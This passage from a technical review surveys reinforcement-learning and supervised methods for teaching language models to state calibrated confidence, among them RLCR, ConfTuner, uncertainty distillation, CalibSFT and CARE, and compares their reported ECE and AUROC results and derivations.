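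Training on correctness first and confidence afterwards failed when the confidence reward applied to the whole output. Given a routine trigonometry problem, the model stated a confidence of 0.005 and replied that the instruction was unclear. Applying both rewards together prevented this, even without crediting the answer and the confidence separately. When both rewards were applied together, adding separate credit made little difference on factual questions and slightly worsened calibration in mathematics, but it raised the AUROC on programming from 0.52 to 0.74.

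*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give both kinds of estimate. The model states one confidence before reasoning, for which the target is the group's share of right answers. It states another after reasoning, for which the target is whether that particular answer is correct.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with one computed from token probabilities. Its method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the high token's share of their combined probability, much as in Kapoor and colleagues' judge. With a written number, reinforcement learning can reward only the values the model happens to state. This share varies continuously, so training can adjust it directly by regression while ordinary reinforcement learning continues to improve the answer. As with a probe, software has to display the confidence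 to the user.

### Using the reasoning as evidence

The rewards described so far depend on the final answer, but a long chain of reasoning may go wrong at an identifiable point. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), which cuts the reasoning off at several points and has the model answer several times from each. The share of correct answers shows how promising the reasoning was at that point. A probe on the hidden states learns to predict this share while the language model trains.

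The reward is the correctness of the final answer plus a margin. The margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other points. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.3, the margin is 0.5. The margin encourages reasoning whose good and bad stages are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't require the probe's probabilities to be accurate, which depends on the probe's own training.

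On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, RLCM had the best accuracy and calibration of the tested methods on AIME 2024 and 2025, and was competitive on the other benchmarks. RLCM takes its confidence from the probe, while RLCR has the model write it as a number, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of how confidence is read.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps the written number and adds a second one, the model's confidence $r$ that its reasoning is sound. It subtracts an extra penalty from the RLCR reward, which is a multiple of $(q-r)^2$ when the answer is right and a multiple of $r^2$ when it is wrong. A right answer with doubtful reasoning should therefore get a lower confidence than one with sound reasoning.

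The extra penalty also changes which stated confidence earns the most reward. If both multiples were 0.5, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn the most at a stated confidence of about 63%. RL-ARC therefore tends to make models understate their confidence, which helps when a model is otherwise overconfident. This fits the results on unfamiliar tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, where the ECE fell from 0.20 with RLCR to 0.16 while the AUROC stayed at 0.54. With Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17 and the AUROC also rose, from 0.66 to 0.69. Accuracy was slightly higher than with RLCR for both models.

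Each of these papers retrained RLCR for its own comparison, and the results differ by more than most of the claimed improvements. On mathematics with a version of Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 in Damani and colleagues' study, 0.58 in Lee and Lee's and 0.85 in the CoCA paper. The papers used different test problems, and the CoCA paper started with a model already trained to follow instructions. Rankings across papers are therefore weak evidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared five methods from the same starting point, and their results, described in a later section, are a better guide.

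## Supervised training on confidence targets as a simpler route

Supervised fine-tuning puts a confidence value directly into the training text, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a good value only after the model happens to state it. The developer estimates how often the model is right, writes that figure after the answer and fine-tunes the model on the result. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, recommend this route because most earlier methods, including LACIE and Kapoor and colleagues' judge, rely on "complex procedures such as reinforcement learning or classifier probing". The training is routine, so most of the work goes into choosing the figure.

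### One label for each type of question

Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of arithmetic question as the label. They divided tasks such as addition and rounding into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each. If it got 32% of a sub-task right, they put "32%" after every answer from that sub-task in the training text, whether the answer was right or wrong. This produced about 10,000 examples.

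"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" describes this approach as less principled and less flexible than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, but easier to implement through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The paper also acknowledges that some labels are poor. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could be given a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

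The training questions mostly involved addition and subtraction. Lin and colleagues then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the questions with several right answers and only 21% on the training questions, so good calibration required much higher confidence than in training. The calibration error below is like ECE, but with equal numbers of answers in each bin:

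| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier / calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, fine-tuned | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, untrained | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, fine-tuned | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

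Lin and colleagues conclude that the stated numbers generalise reasonably well to both tests. That is fair for the questions with several right answers, but on multiplication and division the stated numbers had the highest calibration error of the four.

GPT-3 did almost as well without fine-tuning when the prompt contained 50 labelled examples and the confidence was a weighted average of the model's five most probable numbers. It probably already had the relevant information and only needed to learn how to express it.

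### Turning ten answers into a label

Later methods estimate confidence for each question separately. Suppose a model answers "Who painted *The Night Watch*?" ten times and says Rembrandt six times, Vermeer three times and Frans Hals once. There are two common ways to make a label from these samples:

- The share of right answers is 6 out of 10, so the label is 60. It describes the question, so a reply of "Vermeer" gets 60 as well.
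- The frequency of each answer gives Rembrandt 0.6, Vermeer 0.3 and Hals 0.1. These figures measure agreement, so the developer still has to convert them using graded answers. If answers with a frequency of 0.6 are right only 45% of the time, the label for Rembrandt becomes 45.

Ten samples give a rough estimate of the chance of a right answer. If the true chance is 60%, then about a third of the time the share of right answers will be either 40% or lower or 80% or higher.

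*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses how often the model gives each answer, estimated from 100 samples per question for the larger models. It converts this frequency into a probability that the answer is correct using isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to the accuracy observed at each frequency. Each probability falls into one of five equal ranges, labelled from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and the model learns to write the answer followed by the label. The training data include at most one wrong answer per question.

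The next table compares the trained models with the same models when simply prompted for a confidence phrase. It also gives the AUROC of semantic clustering, which draws 20 answers at test time and groups those with the same meaning. SocialIQA contains questions about social situations.

| Model and test | Prompted: AUROC / accuracy | Semantic clustering: AUROC | Uncertainty distillation: AUROC / accuracy |
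|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.548 / 61.3% | 0.646 | 0.743 / 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 / 68.5% | 0.601 | 0.784 / 65.3% |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 / 63.7% | 0.667 | 0.693 / 60.1% |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 / 72.1% | 0.603 | 0.632 / 71.2% |

With one generated answer per question, the trained models ranked their answers better than semantic clustering did with 20. Hager and colleagues report no notable loss of accuracy, but Llama's accuracy on MMLU was eight percentage points lower than with prompting. They do not report ECE because the five confidence phrases have no exact numerical values.

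Without the conversion step, Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA was 0.680 instead of 0.784. The conversion function never decreases, so it can't rank a less frequent answer above a more frequent one. The gain therefore probably comes from changing which of the five ranges answers fall into. When a model repeats itself, most of its answers have a frequency near 1, and without conversion nearly all of them would get the top phrase.

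The questions used for the conversion should also be new to the model. On FLAN-T5, an older model that had already seen them in training, ordinary token probabilities ranked answers better than uncertainty distillation did (0.892 against 0.873).

Wrong answers in the training data teach the model when to express doubt, but the model may also learn to give wrong answers. When Hager and colleagues raised the limit on wrong answers per question from zero to three for a smaller model they had trained themselves, AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757 and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7%.

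### Training only the confidence tokens

Jang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the answer out of the training loss. Their method, confidence-supervised fine-tuning, has the model reason, answer and then reply to a question about its confidence. The label is the share of right answers among ten samples, and the loss covers only the tokens that state the confidence:

$$L = -\sum_{t \in T_c} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

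Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T_c$ is the set of positions in the confidence statement. The model conditions on the reasoning and the answer but is not trained to reproduce them.

Jang and colleagues trained two small models with LoRA on about 750 GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. Each cell gives the value before and after training:

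| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.506 → 0.813 | 0.207 → 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.496 → 0.630 | 0.473 → 0.178 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.539 → 0.726 | 0.225 → 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.496 → 0.677 | 0.193 → 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.599 → 0.603 | 0.379 → 0.259 |
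| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.541 → 0.616 | 0.166 → 0.111 |

The rise in accuracy is surprising for a method that never trains the answer, although the same weights produce both the reasoning and the confidence. After training, about 20% of Llama's responses on GSM8K included some checking of its own work, up from under 1.5%. Responses with low confidence were longer, which Jang and colleagues read as a sign that uncertainty triggers the checking. But hard problems tend to produce both long solutions and low confidence, so the correlation is weak evidence for this. The increase in checking is better evidence that training changed how the model responds.

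Jang and colleagues also trained Llama on random labels to test whether the labels mattered. Accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with the real labels, which removes most of the gain on GSM8K. ECE was about 0.11, which is 0.05 higher than with the real labels but still only half of what it was before training. Much of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from the model stating very high confidence less often. AUROC would show whether the real labels also taught the model to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they don't report it for the random labels.

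When the trained model stated its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below the untrained model's. The drop was sharp when training included no penalty for drifting from the original model.

### A planned experiment that failed

The choice of training examples can determine whether the method works. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested a similar method on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. He registered the procedure and the success criteria before collecting the data so that he could not adjust them to suit the results.

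Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers set each question's confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Questions were kept only if their most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most of them labelled 95%.

On 1,000 new questions, the filtered training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, this result meant stopping. The training data contained almost no examples of low confidence, so the model could fit it by stating 95% every time. SaySelf's supervised stage has a milder version of this flaw, since it drops every question the model never answered correctly.

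Cacioli then put the 893 excluded questions back and repeated the training with the same settings. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same labels, shuffled between questions, scored 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning the format. The result needs replication because he made this change after seeing the first result and tested it on one model with one random seed.

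Even the successful version stated only two confidence values: 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. The labels help explain why the model used only two values, since Gemma got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 84.6% of the training questions. Wang and colleagues, who use supervised training to prepare models for reinforcement learning, found that 61% of their initial targets were exactly 0 or 1. To compensate, they sampled equal numbers of examples for each target value.

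Accuracy fell to 49.7% without the filter and to 49.6% with it, even though the filtered data contained only right answers, so wrong answers in the training text do not seem to explain the drop. A more likely cause is that the training loss covered the answer as well as the confidence, unlike in Jang and colleagues' method. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the answer format also changed, so the rise may not reflect better knowledge.

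Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves and concludes that the model recovered about three quarters of the available signal. But the 0.999 comes from counting right answers, which requires the answer key. A linear probe on a middle layer of the untrained model is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.837 without extra samples.

### ConfTuner: a loss that needs no target

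ConfTuner, from Li and colleagues, removes the label altogether. It needs one answer per question and a grade for that answer. When the model is about to write its confidence, it has a probability for each possible number. Let $q_i$ be the probability of the number $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1, and let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tokenised Brier loss is

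$$\ell(q, z) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(z - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Each term is the squared error of stating a particular confidence, weighted by the probability that the model states it. Suppose the model puts 80% of its probability on "90%" and the rest on "50%". The loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058 if the answer is right, and 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.698 if it is wrong. If half of such answers are right, the average loss is 0.378. Always stating "50%" would reduce the average to 0.25, so training moves probability towards "50%", even though no training example contains that number.

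As the first section showed, the expected squared error grows with the distance between the stated number and the true chance that the answer is right. ConfTuner's expected loss is an average of these errors, weighted by $q_i$, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the number closest to the true chance, such as "67%" for a true chance of 66.7%. The loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, up to rounding.

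ConfTuner's training is close to reinforcement learning with a Brier reward on the stated confidence, except that it calculates the expected error over all the possible confidence numbers at once instead of trying one at a time. This requires each number to be a single token. Li and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 for Llama but 0 to 9 for the other two models, probably because those models write two-digit numbers as two tokens.

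They trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets, with SaySelf retrained on the same models:

| Model | ECE: untrained / SaySelf / ConfTuner | AUROC: untrained / SaySelf / ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 / 0.249 / 0.108 | 0.592 / 0.592 / 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 / 0.341 / 0.287 | 0.616 / 0.619 / 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 / 0.406 / 0.188 | 0.522 / 0.574 / 0.681 |

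Qwen stayed badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.42 even on HotpotQA. One possible reason is that the loss updates each number in proportion to the probability the model already gives it, so a number with very low probability gains probability slowly. Accuracy was mostly close to the untrained models', but Llama's fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, which tests implicit reasoning.

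Much of the improvement did not require changing the language model's hidden states. Li and colleagues froze Llama and trained only a copy of its output layer, which turns the final hidden state into token probabilities. This classifier had an average ECE of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.108 and 0.674 for ConfTuner. Calibration depended more on the choice of training questions. When trained on HotpotQA, Llama had an ECE of 0.041 on HotpotQA and 0.128 on GSM8K, while training on GSM8K resulted in 0.231 on HotpotQA and 0.075 on GSM8K.

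### Do copied targets limit the result?

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues object to training on constructed confidence targets. They argue that the model's confidence can be only as good as the estimates it copies, and that copying doesn't guarantee perfect calibration even if the method that produced the estimates is designed for it. They don't test these objections, since none of the models in their results were trained on such targets.

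The conversion step in uncertainty distillation shows that the quality of the confidence targets matters. But a model's stated confidence can be more accurate than the individual labels it was trained on, because errors in the labels partly cancel out over many similar questions, as they do when many rough measurements are averaged.

Losing the guarantee is a more serious problem. A model trained on copied numbers, like LoVeC's supervised version, usually states the most common label rather than the average. If 55% of similar questions have the label 0 and 45% have the label 100, the model will state 0, although 45 would be calibrated. Gemma's two-valued output fits this pattern. Taking the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, as Lin and colleagues did in their prompting experiment, would give 45 but requires access to token probabilities.

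In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much work it can take to train a model to copy confidence targets. They trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-14B's trivia answers were right, and used its scores as labels. The model wrote 20 reasoned answers to each question, and a program replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture with 85% confidence, and the program changed this to 66%. Another model then rejected texts whose tone didn't match the new number, and Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen on the rest.

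| | Stated confidence, before | Probe | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| ECE, average of three other factual datasets | 0.542 | 0.056 | 0.113 |

On trivia, the model trained to copy the probe's scores was almost as well calibrated as the probe. On the other datasets, its calibration error was about twice the probe's but still far below the original model's. Labeling all answers to a question with their average probe score reduced this error further, to 0.099.

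Training on the share of right answers among the samples produced a less calibrated model than training on the probe's estimates, even though the share predicted the model's accuracy better. Xi and colleagues suggest that this share varies in ways the model's hidden states do not reflect, so the model can only memorise the variation. If so, a good target must be both accurate and something the model can learn to predict.

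Neither part of the objection applies to ConfTuner, because it has no constructed target and its loss is proper. As with reinforcement learning, it still depends on correct grades, and its guarantee describes the best possible outcome of training. It also trains only the final confidence number. Xi and colleagues found that on a reasoning model, this number could conflict with the confidence expressed in the reasoning. Their own method keeps the two consistent.

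The other methods remain exposed to different degrees. Lin and colleagues' labels are the crudest, because they ignore differences between questions of the same type. Uncertainty distillation corrects its estimates before the model learns to copy them, and Xi and colleagues start from a calibrated probe, but both then use ordinary supervised training. Jang and colleagues and Cacioli both train the model to copy the results of ten samples without correcting them.

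Few studies directly compare supervised training with reinforcement learning. In the LoVeC study of long answers, reinforcement learning had a much lower ECE than supervised training on sentence grades, but only modestly better ranking. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, ConfTuner had an ECE of 0.039 and an AUROC of 0.682, while Rewarding Doubt had 0.026 and 0.879. These results suggest that ConfTuner has similar calibration but much weaker ranking, although only Rewarding Doubt was trained on TriviaQA.

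## When reinforcement learning leaves the stated confidence stuck at a few high values

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only when the model states it, and most open models start out stating almost only high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues call this starting distribution the confidence prior. Qwen3-8B was one of the three models that stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. When they trained it with RLCR on mathematics problems, its average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but it still used only a handful of values. Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole scale.

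### How to recognise the failure

A falling ECE can hide the problem. Wang and colleagues tracked how ECE and AUROC changed during training for RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, three of the methods that reward the answer and the confidence together. ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Training had lowered the general level of confidence while making it worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

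Another sign is a lack of variety. During training, eight answers to the same question contained fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average, and low values were rare even for wrong answers. A raw count can mislead because it includes values stated only once or twice. The effective number of values, the exponential of the distribution's entropy, gives rare values little weight. It is 10 if a model states ten values equally often, but only 1.1 if it states one value 98% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training with RLCR, it was about 7 on mathematics tests, and the three most common values made up 68% of responses. With Rewarding Doubt, which trains only the confidence, the figures were 3.5 and 92%.

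The RLCR model solved 90.8% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 51.8% in MinervaMath, a harder set. Its accuracy fell by 39 percentage points, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7, from roughly 84% to 75%.

The failure was milder on ordinary tests than the training curves suggest. On eight mathematics benchmarks, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. The results differ possibly because training used only questions that the model answered correctly in some of its eight samples and incorrectly in others. This removes the easiest comparisons, between problems the model always solves and problems it never solves. A developer should therefore measure AUROC on a held-out set that includes questions the model always, sometimes and never solves.

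Cacioli offers a quick check to run before training. A model fails if it states fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of its confidence values lie on the same side of 0.5. All seven of his small models failed the screening procedure that begins with this check. The test questions must be hard enough for the model to make a fair number of mistakes, since a model that is right 97% of the time should almost always state high confidence.

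Other studies also found that RLCR models use few values, but not always high ones. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, found that the models mostly stated high, round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. Yang and colleagues report that RLCR pushed their models towards the two ends of the scale. Wang, Zuo and colleagues, who developed RLCM, show a distribution with most values near 0 and a smaller group around 0.5. The mean of this distribution is 0.23, which is hard to reconcile with their benchmark results, where RLCR was overconfident on every test. The distribution probably comes from different responses from those in the benchmarks.

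Confidence values are less useful to software when a model states only a few of them. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested a model trained only for correctness, which stated four different values across 1,000 mathematics problems. Whichever value they used as the threshold for accepting answers, about a third of the accepted answers were wrong, and the error rate never fell below 30%. Wang, Zuo and colleagues used confidence to weight votes among several answers to the same question. With RLCR's confidence values, average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower than with an unweighted vote.

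### Why rarely stated values stay rare

When the model is about to write its confidence, it has a probability $\pi_i$ for each possible value $c_i$. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, given the model's internal state at that point. Stating $c_i$ costs $(c_i-p)^2 + p(1-p)$ on average under the Brier score, and the expected reward $u_i$ is the negative of this cost. Let $J$ be the average of these expected rewards, weighted by how often the model states each value. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the logit of $c_i$, which determines the direction and size of the update, is

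$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the logit. The bracket measures how much better the value is than the average. The factor $\pi_i$ causes the trouble, because a value that the model almost never states gets almost no push, however good it is.

Wang and colleagues use this formula to derive an upper bound on the total update. If one value has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the absolute values of the logit gradients add up to at most $2\varepsilon$. For a value with probability 0.98, the bound is 0.04.

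Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.9 with probability 0.98 and 0.3 with probability 0.02. The expected squared error is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3, so 0.3 is better. But the average error, weighted by how often the model states each value, is 0.563, and the gradient for the logit of 0.3 is only 0.02 × (0.563 − 0.21) = 0.007. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.5 × (0.39 − 0.21) = 0.09, about 13 times as large. In practice, the model also has to sample 0.3 to learn from it, and there is an 85% chance that eight independent samples would not include it.

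ConfTuner averages the error over all the possible numbers, which removes the randomness of sampling but keeps the factor $\pi_i$. In ordinary supervised training, if the training text contains 0.3, the push on that value's logit is $1-\pi_i$, or 0.98 in this example. The push is strongest for values the model seldom states, so supervised training is a natural way to introduce them.

The limit applies to a single update. Small updates can add up over a long run, so the model may still escape. GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group, which enlarges the update when the rewards are nearly equal. *EmoCaliber* (2025), which trains a model to recognise emotions in images, reports a similar failure with RLCR's confidence reward, where most of the stated values were above 0.9. It attributes this to GRPO's division, which magnified tiny differences in reward and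 so kept pushing the model towards extreme values. Removing the division and switching to a logarithmic reward fixed the overconfidence, but the paper made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

Wang and colleagues also show what it costs to miss the right value. Let $C$ be the stated confidence, $Z$ the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and $m_\delta$ the probability that the model states a value less than $\delta$ away from $p$. Then

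$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-Z)^2\big] \ge p(1-p) + \delta^2(1-m_\delta)$$

The average Brier loss is therefore at least the loss that remains with perfectly honest confidence, plus $\delta^2$ times how often the model's confidence is off by $\delta$ or more. In the example above, with $\delta = 0.6$, this lower bound is 0.21 + 0.36 × 0.98 = 0.563, compared with a loss of 0.21 for always stating 0.3.

This bound depends on where the values lie rather than how many there are. A model that could state only 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would always have a value within 0.1 of the true probability that its answer is correct, so choosing the nearest value would add at most 0.01 to the loss. A small set of values does serious harm only when the model can't produce the right one or doesn't choose it.

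### CalibSFT: teaching the whole scale first

CalibSFT starts with 50 responses from the untrained model to each training question. A program grades them and replaces the confidence in each response with a new target. If $s$ is the share of the 50 responses that are right and $z$ is the grade of this particular response (1 or 0), the target is

$$c^* = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)z$$

Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally. If the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and a wrong answer gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the model's success rate.

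They prove that this holds in general, so mixing the targets doesn't change the best single confidence for a question under any proper scoring rule. However, the target can be off for an individual answer. If the model's reasoning makes it certain that its answer is right, it should state a confidence of 1, but the target in this example is 0.7. The advantage is that the targets are much less noisy than plain grades, with about 73% lower variance.

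Equal weights also keep the target at 0.5 or above for every right answer and at 0.5 or below for every wrong one. With a weight of 0.75 on the success rate, a wrong answer to an easy question could get a target of 0.68 while a right answer to a hard one got 0.33. In a smaller experiment that stopped after the supervised stage, AUROC on mathematics was 0.797 with equal weights, 0.759 with a weight of 0.75 on the success rate, 0.733 with the success rate alone, and 0.681 with the grade alone.

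Most of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the next step is to select 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The trained model put 14% of its responses at the extremes of the scale with this balancing and 76% without it. Balancing improved ECE slightly, from 0.164 to 0.142, but lowered AUROC from 0.817 to 0.799. The case for balancing therefore depends on whether it helps the later reinforcement learning, which this comparison did not include.

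Balancing has the side effect of making the average target about 0.5, whatever the model's real accuracy. On GSM8K, where the model is right about 95% of the time, CalibSFT alone raised the ECE from 0.034 to 0.306. Because so few answers are wrong, nearly all of that error must be underconfidence.

The model learns to reproduce the reasoning and answer only from correct responses, but it learns to state confidence from all responses. Wang and colleagues also average the loss separately over the reasoning and the confidence, so that the few confidence tokens count as much as thousands of reasoning tokens. Training the model to imitate wrong reasoning as well left accuracy at 58.5% but reduced AUROC from 0.799 to 0.767. Without the separate averaging, AUROC fell to 0.617.

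Training on the confidence tokens alone cut accuracy from 59.3% to 43.6%. Jang and colleagues also trained only on those tokens, but their models became more accurate. They used LoRA and far fewer examples, which may have kept the models closer to their original behaviour.

### Five methods with and without CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues then applied five reinforcement learning methods to Qwen3-8B, with and without CalibSFT. All the training questions were mathematical. The table shows averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. Arrows show the change from leaving CalibSFT out to including it:

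| Method | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Other tests: AUROC | Other tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Correctness-only (RLVR) | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.694 → 0.713 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.699 → 0.739 | 0.240 → 0.189 |
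| CoCA | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.668 → 0.712 | 0.241 → 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.681 → 0.728 | 0.324 → 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.622 → 0.630 | 0.480 → 0.174 |

CalibSFT improved both measures for every method on both groups of tests. Average accuracy also rose, by 1.2 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on the other tests. Repeating the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds gave similar results. CalibSFT also helped a model other than Qwen. With RLCR on Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller Google model, it reduced the average ECE over six tests from 0.234 to 0.125 and raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.740.

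CalibSFT does not replace reinforcement learning. Used alone, it nearly halved the ECE on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but AUROC there fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model stated lower confidence in general, but its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers less well. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised AUROC above 0.71 with four of the five methods. The exception, C3RL, reached only 0.630, still below the untrained model, and its two-sided calibration reward does little to encourage fine distinctions.

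With CalibSFT, the effective number of confidence values that RLCR stated on the non-mathematical tests rose from 7 to 73. This doesn't prove that the greater variety caused the improvement. CalibSFT also helped when the model could say only "low", "medium" or "high", raising RLCR's AUROC on mathematics from 0.736 to 0.796. The supervised stage teaches the model both to use more values and when to use each one, and the experiments don't separate these two effects. Training on the same balanced targets, but shuffled between responses, would show how much of the improvement comes from variety alone.

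The benefit of CalibSFT is clearest when someone wants a guaranteed error rate. Wang and colleagues used half of the test questions to choose a confidence threshold that would, with 95% certainty, keep the error rate among accepted answers below a limit. They then measured the share of answers that passed the threshold on the other half. For mathematics with a 10% limit, CalibSFT raised this share from 31% to 63% for RLCR and from zero to 52% for CoCA. A perfect ranking of the answers would have let 82% pass. On the other tests, none of the five methods could guarantee even a 20% error rate without CalibSFT. With it, 17% to 23% of answers passed, compared with 55% for a perfect ranking.

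### The errors that remain

An average ECE between 0.17 and 0.19 on unfamiliar tests is still high, and some tests were worse. On three sets of factual questions where the model was right only 21% to 25% of the time, adding CalibSFT to RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.48–0.56 to 0.31–0.36, but the model was still badly overconfident. Anyone using the model on obscure facts would need to rescale its confidence using graded answers to similar questions.

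CalibSFT lowered the ECE in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test. Most of the clearest exceptions were tests on which the model was already usually right. On DROP, a reading test, DCPO's ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.136. The original ECE was low because the confidence values clustered around the model's accuracy, but the AUROC was only 0.593. CalibSFT raised the AUROC to 0.759, making the stated numbers much more useful for finding errors, though less accurate as probabilities. On GSM8K, the ECE with Rewarding Doubt rose from 0.163 to 0.177. Reinforcement learning had removed only some of the underconfidence that came from the balanced training data.

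### Changing the reward instead

Rodriguez and Rohrbach tackle the same problem without a supervised stage. Their method, CARE (cross-question abstention reward estimation), compares answers to different questions during reinforcement learning. In mathematics training, it pools 384 answers to 12 questions and sorts them by stated confidence. It then finds the lowest confidence threshold for accepting answers that keeps their error rate within a given limit. CARE rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalizes the reverse. If the threshold is 0.5, a right answer at 0.7 earns 0.04 and one at 0.3 loses 0.04. CARE repeats this for seven error limits from 0 to 25%, and adds two rewards for using less common confidence values.

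On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was 0.837 with CARE and 0.678 with RLCR. The share of answers that could be accepted with at most 5% errors was 42.4% with CARE and 0.8% with RLCR. This gap exaggerates the difference in ranking, because when a model states only a few confidence values, a threshold can only accept or reject answers in large blocks. With 20% errors allowed, the shares were 76% with CARE and 57% with RLCR. CARE trains for ranking more than for calibrated probabilities, and even after rescaling, its ECE on mathematics was 0.125, compared with 0.087 for RLCR.

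Varied confidence values were not enough here either. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach kept the rewards for unusual values but removed the threshold rewards, the share of answers accepted at a 5% error rate dropped to 16.3%. The error rate averaged over all levels of acceptance was 0.193, the same as RLCR's.

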